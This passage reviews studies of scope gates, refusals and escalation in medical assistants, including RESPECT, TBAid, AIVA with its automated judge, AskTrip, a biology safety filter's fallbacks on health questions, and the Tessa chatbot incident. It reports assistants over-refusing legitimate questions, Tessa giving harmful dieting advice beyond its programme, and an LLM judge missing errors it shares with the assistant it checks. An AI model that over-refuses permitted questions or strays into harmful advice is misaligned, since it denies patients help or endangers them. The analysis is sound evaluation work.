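Most of the experiments so far scored only the decision whether to answer a question. Evaluations of complete assistants also cover the reply a user gets to a question the assistant should not answer, and they test the gate together with retrieval and the language model's own tendency to hedge or refuse.

### A consent assistant with and without its gate

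People considering a medical study need to understand what it involves and then decide freely whether to join. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built an assistant to answer potential participants' questions about a low-risk study of cognitive training. Its knowledge base holds 36 question-and-answer pairs drawn from the consent form. A search finds the three pairs most similar to a new question, and the language model GPT-4o-mini writes a reply from them.

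An SVM gate checks each question first. The researchers trained it on the 36 answerable questions and on 50 that the consent form cannot answer. Those 50 are near-distribution examples, since they all concern research on people at risk of cognitive impairment. When the gate rejects a question, the assistant replies that it doesn't know the answer and refers the person to the study team.

The researchers tested the assistant on 36 legitimate questions and 100 problem questions that it should decline. The problem questions were of four kinds:

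- Ambiguous questions, which lack the context needed for an accurate answer.
- Misleading questions, which contain a false premise.
- Ethically inappropriate questions, which ask for something other than information, such as advice on whether to take part.
- Out-of-domain questions, which concern this type of research but go beyond the consent form.

The table compares RESPECT with three simpler versions. The counts of legitimate questions follow from the paper's rounded rates.

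| Version | Problem questions declined, of 100 | Legitimate questions answered, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole consent form in the prompt | 90 | 36 |
| Retrieval without the gate | 94 | 31 |
| Retrieval with the gate (RESPECT) | 97 | 25 |
| Three random pairs, no gate | 100 | 11 |

Most of the refusals came from the language model. Without a gate, it declined 94 of the 100 problem questions. When given random pairs, it declined all 100, along with 25 legitimate questions. Adding the gate to ordinary retrieval stopped three more problem questions and six more legitimate ones.

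The legitimate questions were also easy, because GPT-4o-mini had produced them by rewording the 36 questions in the knowledge base, which the gate was trained on. RESPECT would probably refuse more than 11 in 36 of the legitimate questions that nobody had anticipated.

### The Refusal-Utility Curve

Giorgi and colleagues propose a curve to display this trade-off. For each gate threshold λ, they calculate

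*R*(λ) = problem questions declined / all problem questions

*U*(λ) = legitimate questions answered / all legitimate questions

and plot utility *U* against appropriate refusal *R*. The more familiar ROC curve plots *U* against the false acceptance rate, which is 1 − *R*. The new curve is therefore its mirror image, and for a gate acting alone the area under it equals the AUROC. RESPECT's area is 0.81.

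That figure is of limited use for choosing a setting. Even if the gate let every question through, the language model would still decline about 94 of the 100 problem questions and answer only about 31 of the 36 legitimate ones. Changing the threshold can therefore vary the complete assistant's correct refusals only between about 94 and 100. But an AUROC also averages over settings at which a gate alone would let most problem questions pass. The two middle rows of the table are more useful for deciding whether to switch the gate on.

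### When the exchange is worth making

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 900 are legitimate. At the rates in the table, the gate would stop three more problem questions and refuse 150 more legitimate ones. It would be worth having only if answering one problem question did as much harm as refusing 50 legitimate questions. If π is the share of problem questions, the harm ratio has to exceed

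5.6 × (1 − π) / π

because the gate lowers utility by 16.7 percentage points and raises appropriate refusal by 3. When half of all questions are problem questions, a ratio of about 6 is enough.

A reasonable ratio depends on the study and on what happens after a refusal. Giorgi and colleagues suggest favouring utility in a minimal-risk study like theirs and accepting more refusals in a riskier one. A refusal does little harm to a person who can phone the study team, but someone who finds phoning difficult may sign the form without having understood it. For the knee assistant, a ratio of 50 might be reasonable for questions about ibuprofen and blood thinners, but it would be hard to defend for questions about showering.

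The evaluation is too small to determine the size of either effect. McNemar's test compares two systems on the same questions by counting the questions where their outcomes differ. If the gate changed the outcome for three problem questions, all for the better, the exact test gives *p* = 0.25, so the improvement could easily be chance. If it changed the outcome for six legitimate questions, all for the worse, the test gives *p* = 0.03. The evidence that the gate rejects legitimate questions is thus stronger than the evidence that it catches problem ones. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for RESPECT's utility runs from 53% to 82%.

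Utility also counts answers regardless of their quality. A reviewer noticed that RESPECT avoided giving exact payment figures, even when asked for them directly, so a participant who wanted to know the amount would have received a reply that left it out.

The version with the whole consent form in its prompt answered every legitimate question. Another language model rated its answers to the reworded questions closer to the reference answers than RESPECT's (0.90 against 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1). But it also answered ten problem questions, while RESPECT answered three. A developer whose knowledge base is one short document should probably try this simpler design before adding retrieval and a gate.

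### In-scope questions that an assistant should decline

The question "Should I join this study?" is within the consent assistant's subject, and the form covers the risks, benefits and payment. A language model could write an accurate and persuasive reply. Giorgi and colleagues argue that the assistant should decline to answer, because advice could influence a decision that has to be voluntary. They have the same concern about reassurance and speculation about risks. This case is similar to the knee patient who wants to remove their own stitches.

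A gate trained to recognise unanswerable questions won't necessarily stop a request for advice on taking part. The researchers deliberately trained their gate on answerability and tested it on the harder problem of whether an answer would be appropriate. But their results combine all four kinds of problem question, so the 97% doesn't show whether the three questions RESPECT still answered were all requests for advice on taking part.

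### Three retrieval designs under one scope policy

In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested three assistants, much like the knee assistant, for patients recovering from plastic and reconstructive surgery. The first searched for relevant passages, as an ordinary RAG system does. The second used a knowledge graph, a network of short facts that link symptoms, complications, medicines and actions. The third combined the two methods. All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and followed the same policy of answering routine questions from the sources, directing emergencies to urgent care and politely declining anything unrelated to recovery.

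Three clinicians judged every reply without knowing which design had produced it. The table shows how many replies at least two of them judged correct.

| Questions | Graph only | Passages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, of 200 | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| Emergency, of 20 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Out-of-scope, of 30 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| All 250 | 140 | 237 | 242 |

The combined design was right 96.8% of the time overall, but five of its eight errors were on emergencies, which made up only 8% of the questions. Both designs that retrieved passages missed one patient's hot, swollen, painful leg, a possible sign of a blood clot, and another's sudden loss of sensation in an arm. They also mishandled three of six less severe but still urgent cases, a group that included signs of wound infection and a dislodged drain. Their accuracy on emergencies was 75%, but with only 20 such questions, the 95% confidence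 interval runs from 53% to 89%.

The graph-only design often failed to match a patient's words to its own terms. For instance, it did not connect "can I have a bath?" with its entry on shower restrictions. Although it answered half the routine questions wrongly, it scored well on refusals, declining as many out-of-scope questions as the combined design. Prabha and colleagues attribute the refusals to a rule-based check that all three designs ran before retrieval, and they recommend building scope checks as a separate step.

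All 30 out-of-scope questions were far-distribution, on subjects such as entertainment, finance, sport and the weather. None came from a patient who had had a different kind of operation, so a score of 28 out of 30 is no evidence that the assistant would recognise the hip patient's question as out of scope. The passages-only design answered five of the 30, three more than the other designs. That difference could be chance, but any errors on questions this far out of scope suggest that errors on nearer ones would be more common.

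The study also left out routine questions that the sources could not answer, because the researchers took every reference answer from those sources. It did include questions that depend on personal details, such as an appointment time or a change of medication. For these, the clinicians accepted replies in which the assistant explained that it had no access to the patient's data and referred the patient to the surgical team.

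### Nearer questions about a contested disease

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) used out-of-scope questions more closely related to the system's subject. ARCagent answers questions about ME/CFS, a long-term illness in which exertion makes symptoms worse. Guidelines disagree about how to treat it, so the system retrieves passages from ten sources and points out conflicts between them. Its 1,200-question test has eight categories, one of which, scope boundary, consists of requests the system should decline, such as requests for a prescription.

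ARCagent scored 81.2% on scope boundaries and between 92.5% and 99.4% on the other seven categories. All nine comparison models also did worst on scope boundaries. GPT-5.5 scored 73.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.7%, while four specialised medical models scored between 39.5% and 54.6%.

These percentages measure how fully the replies covered the key points Chen listed for each question, not how often the assistants refused. A small language model judged the coverage. An assistant could decline a prescription request and still lose marks for leaving out another required point. Chen also checked that the scope questions were clearly out of scope and not borderline, which probably made them easier than the questions a clinic would receive.

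Retrieval alone did not improve the scope score. The underlying model, Grok-4.20, scored 76.1% on its own and 74.3% with a simpler form of retrieval. Chen credits the full system's gain to its register of conflicts between guidelines. The register covers disputes over treatment, diagnosis and the disease's name, so it isn't obvious why it would help with a request for a prescription.

### Replies other than a full answer

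In one of Chen's examples, a clinician asks what heart-rate limit to recommend to a patient with ME/CFS. ARCagent replies that no validated universal figure exists, but still gives the clinician usable guidance by explaining how to keep activity within the patient's available energy.

The table lists six possible responses, with examples from the knee assistant.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
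|---|---|---|
| Decline | The assistant has nothing useful to offer | A question about tax |
| Say what is missing | The sources have a gap | "The leaflets don't mention that dressing" |
| Ask a clarifying question | One fact decides the answer | "Which joint did you have replaced?" |
| Answer in part | Only part of the request is in scope | Advice on showering, but not on ibuprofen |
| Redirect | Someone else can answer | The pharmacist's phone number |
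| Escalate | The person may be in danger | "Call an ambulance now" |

A bare refusal is the easiest response to build, but users like it least. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. They also didn't rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of one that never did. People asking about their own health might care more about accuracy, but a hospital that tuned its assistant to satisfaction ratings could still end up rewarding it for guessing.

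In some versions of the experiment, the system explained its refusals by saying that it had found too little or conflicting information. These explanations made people more satisfied when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. Better wording is therefore unlikely to make users more satisfied with an assistant that refuses three in ten legitimate questions, as RESPECT did.

A clarifying question is the most useful response to the hip patient who asks "When may I shower?" It would also suit the ambiguous questions in the RESPECT test, although only refusals earned credit there. An assistant should correct the premise of a misleading question. If someone asks whether to join a study, it could summarize the risks and benefits and remind them that the choice is theirs. An assistant that did all this might get a worse refusal score than RESPECT but serve participants better.

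*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines "partial compliance" as general information that a person cannot act on, given without any sign of refusal. Such replies need more care because a patient may not realise that their question has gone unanswered. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) tests how well a simulated doctor explains a report to a patient. Its scoring rules, by contrast, require a prompt, direct refusal of out-of-scope requests and deduct marks for answering in part first.

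Both concerns are reasonable, and a hospital can address both by having the assistant handle each question in a message separately. If a knee patient asks about showering and ibuprofen together, the assistant can answer the showering question fully and should send the ibuprofen question to the pharmacist rather than give a vague, partial answer.

Redirection helps only if the patient knows whom to contact and how soon. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* describes a Mayo Clinic assistant that referred patients to their healthcare provider when it could not answer. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* describes a protocol for a trial with surgical patients, in which the system gives one standard reply to questions outside the knowledge base, requests to change medication and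 emergency symptoms such as severe breathlessness. The reply reminds patients to consult their doctor, nurse, clinic or emergency service "as appropriate", but a breathless patient may not know which is appropriate. The system also flags these messages for the research team, but their review may come too late in an emergency.

### A refusal followed by a list of tuberculosis symptoms

In *TBAid*, Meka, Singh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers only questions about tuberculosis. When they asked it for the symptoms of a heart attack, it replied that it could not provide them and advised anyone with concerns to consult a healthcare provider immediately. It then listed the symptoms of tuberculosis, including chest pain, and advised anyone with those symptoms to see a provider for diagnosis and treatment.

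The researchers present this reply as a successful rejection, and it is one if we only count refusals. But someone who asks about heart attacks may be having chest pain. The reply never mentions an emergency service, and it lists chest pain among the symptoms of a disease that develops over weeks. A frightened reader could take the list as a reason to wait for an appointment.

The system prompt makes the problem worse because it requires a polite refusal "and nothing more" for questions about any other medical condition, with no exception for emergencies. The advice to see a provider immediately was the most useful part of the reply, but a model that followed this instruction strictly would have left it out. By contrast, Lei and colleagues' prompt for CareCompanion includes an example in which a user reports constant chest pain and the assistant tells them to call emergency services instead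 of giving its standard refusal.

TBAid's published code also has a keyword filter that runs before the model. It passes any message that contains a listed string, such as "tb", "cough" or "ct", and answers all others with a fixed refusal and a request for a question about tuberculosis. "I have crushing pain down my left arm" contains none of the strings, so the filter would block it with a reply that doesn't mention medical help. "Heartburn" would pass because it contains the letters "tb". The question about heart attacks contains no listed string either, but the printed reply clearly came from the model, so the filter was apparently not active when the researchers recorded it.

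Meka and colleagues report that TBAid rejected 100% of off-topic questions, but two of their other examples show that they count rejections loosely. TBAid declined to discuss diabetes but then described its treatment with diet and other lifestyle changes. It also declined to advise on vitamin D but then discussed whether it might help prevent tuberculosis. Both replies would probably lose marks under the stricter scoring rules for patient education.

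### Why the emergency check must come first

An emergency can involve any part of the body, whatever subject the assistant covers. If the scope check runs first, it blocks questions about out-of-scope emergencies before they reach the emergency check.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages to the knee assistant describe emergencies, 10 of them unrelated to knees. The scope gate stops 8 of those 10 and lets the in-scope messages through. The emergency check recognises 75% of the emergencies that reach it, the same rate as the better postoperative designs.

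| Order of checks | Emergencies that reach the emergency check | Emergencies escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Scope first | 12 | 9 |
| Emergency first | 20 | 15 |

If the scope check runs first, making it more accurate means that the assistant escalates fewer emergencies. A perfect scope check would stop all 10 out-of-scope emergencies before they reached the emergency check, and the assistant would escalate only seven or eight patients. Running both checks at the same time works as well as running the emergency check first, provided that an emergency result always overrides a scope refusal.

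*MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, triages messages before retrieval and answers urgent ones with replies that experts wrote in advance. Its triage categories include mental health crises and domestic violence, which a gate that admits only questions about pregnancy might well reject. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* similarly recommends that escalation take precedence over "closure" when a mistake could cause serious harm.

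The postoperative designs looked for emergencies before retrieving anything and still mishandled at least five of 20, so putting the check first does not make it reliable. Prabha and colleagues recommend strict keyword rules that send critical symptoms, such as swelling in one leg, straight to emergency services. They also want a clinician to review every reply before a patient sees it.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health assistant recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 replies to emergencies that required immediate hospital treatment. The 64 replies covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack. The assistant made no such errors in 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke. A check that catches textbook emergencies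 can therefore still miss those that depend on how an illness is progressing.

The assistant's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, also appeared inconsistently. It was in all 16 replies to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of 16 when the same description included normal test results. Developers therefore need to test emergency checks on descriptions that include irrelevant details.

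The message alone may not show how urgent a symptom is. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that uses, besides the message, the patient's type of care and a profile with details such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. A sore calf is likewise more worrying a week after a knee replacement than after a long walk, so the patient's record would help the knee assistant recognize emergencies as well as judge scope.

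When information is incomplete, the assistant can ask for more or assume the worst. *TeleMedBench* (2026) allows the assistant to ask about up to four warning signs in one message, offer "none of these" as an answer, and leave all other questions for later. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) accepts immediate escalation without questions when the warning signs are already clear. The triage prompt in *Script Gap* (2025), for maternal and newborn care, instructs the model to choose "emergency" whenever it cannot decide between that and "insufficient information".

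Most messages are not emergencies, so assuming the worst gives some patients emergency advice they don't need. If the knee assistant's check wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980 messages, 49 patients would get this advice unnecessarily, alongside the 15 who needed it. A short question about warning signs could spare many of the 49 a trip to hospital, but it would cause a small delay for patients whose first message was unclear. For a general question such as TBAid's about heart attacks, the assistant can begin with one sentence telling anyone who has chest pain now to call an ambulance, and then explain that it covers only tuberculosis. It doesn't need to make a diagnosis or ask a follow-up question.

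## Records and incidents from systems in use

In an evaluation, researchers choose the questions and know in advance which ones the assistant should answer. Once a system is in use, people write whatever they like, and someone has to judge the replies afterwards.

### Five months of questions at Mayo Clinic

AIVA, an AI assistant, answers Mayo Clinic patients' questions before and after a procedure, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and the clinic's approved educational material. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 interactions with 112 patients in Minnesota and Florida between 5 March and 6 August 2026. Two physicians judged each interaction independently and settled disagreements by discussion, bringing in a third physician when necessary.

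AIVA's scope is much wider than the knee assistant's. It covers fasting, medicines, symptoms and recovery for whichever procedure the patient is having, so the hip patient's question about showering and the question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner would both be in scope. The table shows the physicians' verdicts and how often an automated judge's verdicts matched them.

| Physicians' verdict | Interactions | Automated judge agreed |
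|---|---|---|
| In scope, adequate reply | 884 | 832 |
| In scope, inadequate reply | 324 | 294 |
| Out of scope, handled properly | 44 | 42 |
| Out of scope, wrongly engaged | 33 | 28 |

Only 77 interactions (6%) were out of scope. AIVA handled 44 of them properly and wrongly engaged with the other 33, a false acceptance rate of 43% (95% confidence interval 32% to 54%). These interactions were largely administrative requests, questions about insurance, thanks and small talk, and under the study's rules an unsupported answer about insurance counts the same as an inappropriate reply to "thank you". The 43% is therefore weak evidence of how AIVA would handle a medical question just outside its scope.

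The totals do not give an escalation rate, because correct escalations are counted among the 884 adequate replies and missed and unnecessary ones among the 324 inadequate replies. The 324 also include wrong answers, incomplete answers and cases where AIVA had no answer because of a gap in its sources or its search, so over-refusal cannot be separated from error.

In-scope failures outnumbered out-of-scope ones by about ten to one. AIVA replied adequately to 73% of in-scope questions, whereas Prabha and colleagues found that two of three postoperative designs answered nearly all of 200 routine questions correctly. The systems and marking methods differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Prabha and colleagues took every reference answer from the assistants' sources, but real patients do not know what those sources contain. AIVA's developers also relied on simulated questions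 at first, in 750 interactions, according to *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*.

### One model checking another's replies

The automated judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the patient's question, AIVA's reply, the procedure and the relevant guidance, and had access to its own collection of approved material. Its prompt set out the physicians' rules as a series of decisions, starting with whether the question was in scope. Collaco and colleagues refined that prompt on 132 questions that two physicians had written, then used it unchanged on the real interactions.

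The judge and the physicians gave the same verdict on 93.1% of interactions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most interactions fall into one category. If both had assigned their verdicts at random but in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 53.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.931 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.85

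If the physicians had read only the 372 replies that the judge marked as wrong, they would have avoided 71% of the reading and still found 322 of the 357 replies that they considered wrong.

The 35 they would have missed include five of AIVA's 33 wrong engagements. The judge classed all five as adequate answers to in-scope questions. Five is a small number, but the pattern is a concern for near-distribution questions because the judge made the same mistake as the assistant. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for both jobs may make such shared mistakes more likely.

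Conversely, the judge marked as inadequate 50 replies that the physicians had accepted. Half of these were relevant but did not answer the patient's precise question, for example about timing. Another ten gave generic emergency advice instead of addressing the patient's concern. The judge was arguably right about some of them.

A judge can do much worse on a different task. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a judge rated 6,291 replies to rheumatology questions. Its agreement with physicians on how closely the replies followed the guidelines was only 0.38 on AC2, another measure that corrects for chance. One of the chatbots repeated its guideline's outdated statement that no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis. A judge that relied on the same guideline would probably have accepted the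 reply.

### Clinicians' questions rejected for their typing

Trip Database runs a search engine for clinical evidence and AskTrip, a service that answers clinicians' questions. Trip Database's *From rejection to guidance* (2025) explains that AskTrip rejects questions that are too vague, identify a patient or are not really clinical. When Trip Database later reviewed a batch of about fifty rejected questions, most turned out to be badly typed or very short, rather than unsafe or out of scope.

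"Immunotherapy in TNBC" (triple-negative breast cancer) is a topic rather than a question, but its clinical content is clear. Another clinician gave a patient's vitamin B12 level, named the drug that had lowered it, and asked "tehn what is the reccomeneded dose for oral replaceement?" The filter rejected this as vague despite these details. It also rejected several questions in Spanish, a language AskTrip supports, over missing accents, capital letters or unusual phrasing. In some cases, AskTrip then suggested a rewrite that only corrected the typing errors, so the software could recover the meaning.

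These errors are the reverse of accepting a near-distribution question. The topic is in scope and only the form is unusual, as with the reworded vaccine questions that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' ball filter rejected. A filter that responds to form could reject "shwer when??" from a knee patient and accept a carefully written question from a hip patient.

Trip Database proposes that AskTrip have three possible responses instead of two. It would answer well-formed questions directly. It would tidy up messy ones, show the clinician its interpretation and then answer. It would reject a question or ask for clarification only when the question isn't clinical, is in an unsupported language or has no recoverable meaning, and it would give the real reason.

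Showing the patient the rewritten question matters because rewriting can remove the detail that puts the original out of scope. If the knee assistant rewrote "new hip, shower?" as "When may I shower after joint replacement?", its gate would be more likely to accept the question. The patient could correct the mistake only if they saw the new wording.

The review covers one batch and doesn't compare the fifty rejections with the number of questions AskTrip accepted, so it cannot give a rate of over-refusal. It also cannot show false acceptances, because it included only rejected questions.

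### Cancer questions and a filter for dangerous biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches, each once in a new conversation.

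Fable 5's filter sent 243 of the 500 (48.6%) to the other model. Fable 5 answered 236 in full, and the filter cut off the remaining 21 answers partway. The rate varied widely by topic, though some groups are small.

| Topic | Questions | Sent to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 19 | 32% |
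| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26% |

The filter flagged 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer" and all ten that contained "spread". It flagged "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" It flagged one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment and 63% of those about prognosis or severity. Questions about treatment tend to use fewer disease terms, so the study can't separate the effect of a question's type from the effect of its vocabulary.

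A gate on a clinical assistant is meant to identify questions the assistant should answer, whereas Anthropic's biology filter is meant to identify requests that Fable 5 should not answer, such as help with making a biological weapon. Ordinary health questions are near-distribution for this filter because they fall outside the set it is meant to catch but can share much of the vocabulary. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that a question about whether cold sores are contagious uses some of the same words as a request to synthesise a pathogen. When the filter catches such a question, it makes the same kind of mistake as a gate that lets in the hip patient, but the effect on the user is the opposite, because the user doesn't get the intended answer to a harmless question. Health-ORSC-Bench measures a similar mistake in models' own refusals.

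Anthropic chose to accept these mistakes. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is mainly about cybersecurity, describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block, and says the company made it much larger than in any previous launch. The RESPECT consent assistant involves the same trade-off, but the harm from wrongly answering a question could be far greater with Fable 5.

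Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected. That figure covers every use of the model, so it can be true alongside the 48.6%. If one session in twenty were about health and half of those triggered the filter, health questions would cause fallbacks in only 2.5% of all sessions. The overall rate can therefore be low even when the rate is very high among people whose questions are closest to the filter's target.

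The 48.6% is not a refusal rate. Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record Opus 4.8's replies, and it may have answered most of the questions well. They consider the 21 interrupted answers more worrying, because a reader may get part of the advice without the qualification that would have followed. They took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which over-represented some kinds of question, but adjusting for this changed the overall rate by only about one percentage point.

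Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same questions, declined 95. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5's filter had flagged. So a hospital that switched from one company's model to another's could change which of its patients' questions go unanswered, even if it left its own assistant unchanged.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. If the same reduction applied to the 500 questions, the number sent to the other model would fall from 243 to about 36, or 7%. But Anthropic measured the reduction across its products, not on these questions, so the true figure could be quite different. The filter still catches many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design, which now go to Claude Opus 5.

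In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request switches to another model automatically, and a notice names the model that answered. Developers who use the programming interface have to set up this switch themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Until they do, a blocked request returns only a code for why the model stopped. A knee assistant without the switch could show a patient an empty reply to a question about an infected wound, and the hospital might not notice unless it counted these codes.

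### Tessa, the chatbot that gave dieting advice

The best-known case of a health chatbot leaving its scope is that of Tessa, in 2023. Researchers at several US universities had designed Tessa to deliver Body Positive, a programme for preventing eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. Women who already appeared to have one could not join the trial and were referred to other help.

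The programme had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as body image, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran the software. Tessa used a simple form of abstention. If a user asked something that the script did not cover, it replied that it had no good answer and returned to the programme.

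The script also failed when Tessa asked one user to set a small goal for healthy eating. The user wrote "Don't eat", and the scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back for her hard work. The researchers found this by reading transcripts and rewrote the line, but the new version still did not address her plan not to eat.

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those it deemed to have one. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that later in 2022, Cass added a component that could compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that this "enhanced question and answer feature" was part of a systems upgrade covered by NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that NEDA had not been told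 about the change and would not have approved it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both accounts.

In May 2023, news reports that NEDA was closing its staffed helpline led many people to try its chatbot, Tessa, over the Memorial Day weekend. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. When she asked further questions, Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body. It still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit", according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

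NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Thorbecke's *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* quotes NEDA's statement that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program". NEDA's first explanations turned out to be doubtful. Thompson blamed "bad actors", and a statement in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* claimed that someone had hacked the chatbot. Rauws was still looking for the cause at that point, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. His later account of the upgrade is a simpler explanation, because a system that can compose new answers can depart from its script without being hacked.

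The advice was unrelated to the programme's purpose but very close to its subject. Healthy eating and exercise were both on Tessa's original list of topics, so a filter that checked only the topic would probably have let Maxwell's questions through. Rauws told the newspapers that Cass had restricted Tessa to specific topics and authoritative sources, and that its answers recommended consulting a professional. Dieting advice can meet all three conditions. Advice to eat at a moderate calorie deficit is ordinary for a healthy adult who wants to lose weight, and might sound harmless to most people, as Maxwell pointed out, but it can make an eating disorder worse.

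Conason's message said she had an eating disorder. Tessa's programme was not for people who already had one, so the right response was a referral.

NEDA had received at least one warning, in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this wording came from the script, not the new component, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the designers, denied that her team had written it. The wording was quickly removed, but NEDA still did not discover that the software had changed.

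### Missing denominators and missing users

Rauws also told The New York Times that the new feature had failed to follow its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. Thompson said there were 28,000 messages that weekend, so if the rate applied to them, about 28 replies would have broken the guidelines. But Rauws did not explain whether the percentage referred to messages or conversations, what period it covered, or who had checked them. Many of that weekend's users were also testing Tessa on purpose, so their messages, like those from the 4chan raid on a vaccine chatbot, were not representative of ordinary use. More than 5,000 people had used the programme in the preceding 15 months, but that figure counts users, so it can't be compared with the 28,000 messages.

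Tessa's failure came to light because experts recognised its advice as harmful and published it. A patient who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain and may rate it highly. Ratings are also biased in the other direction. Trip Database's *Learning from user feedback* (2026) reports that about 15% of several hundred ratings of AskTrip's answers were low, and notes that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Both biases are hard to correct without reading the answers.

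A record of refusals has a different gap. When AskTrip rejects a question, the clinician may rephrase it, search elsewhere or give up, and the last two look the same in a log. Since 2025, AskTrip has offered rewritten versions of a rejected question that the user can choose with one click. This could help a little, because each click is a sign that the original question deserved an answer.

The biggest gap in the records concerns near-distribution questions that the gate accepts. In the theory section's example, the gate received 1,000 questions, answered 899 and turned away 101. The hospital could easily review the 101, but they include only 10 of the 50 near-distribution questions. The other 40 are among the 899 answered questions, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A hospital that studied only its rejections would find 45 wrongly refused knee patients and might lower the threshold,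 which would let more near-distribution questions through.

### Sampling the answers that nobody questioned

To find the missing 40, clinicians have to read some of the accepted questions and answers. A random sample of 200 of the 899 would contain about nine of the 40, enough for a rough estimate of how common they are. It would be much less useful for finding rare dangerous answers, because if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including one.

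The hospital can find more errors for the same effort by reading more answers from groups where it expects them, such as questions that barely cleared the threshold or that mention a medicine. It then has to weight the results. Suppose 100 of roughly 900 accepted questions barely cleared the threshold, and 16 of those are near-distribution, compared with 24 of the other 800. Clinicians who read 50 from the first group and 100 from the second would expect to find eight and three. The raw share is 11 out of 150, or 7.3%, which is too high because the sample over-represents the first group. Scaling each result up to the size of its group gives the right figure:

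(100 × 8/50 + 800 × 3/100) / 900 = 40 / 900 ≈ 4.4%

The second group has to stay in the sample even though it yields fewer errors, because a hip patient's "When may I shower?" gets the same score as a knee patient's, and that score can be far above the threshold.

Reviewers also need the patient's record. From the text alone, a clinician would mark the hip patient's question as in scope and the answer as correct. Reviewers should judge scope and correctness separately, as Mayo's physicians did, because the gate has still let an out-of-scope question through even when the answer is correct. It would also help to hide the gate's score from them, so that a confident score doesn't influence their verdict.

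An automated judge can read every answer, but a hospital can estimate how many errors it misses only if physicians check a random sample of the answers it passes. Mayo's judge passed 913 replies, of which the physicians considered 35 wrong. A random sample of 100 of those replies would contain about four of the wrong ones on average.

Reviewing transcripts need not take very long. Seven members of Tessa's original team, helped by students, read the transcripts every month for half a year, more than 150,000 messages in total. This took them at most 60 hours, or less than a second and a half per message. At that speed a reader can notice a broken conversation but would probably miss a subtle clinical error, so a hospital would do better to read far fewer answers more carefully.

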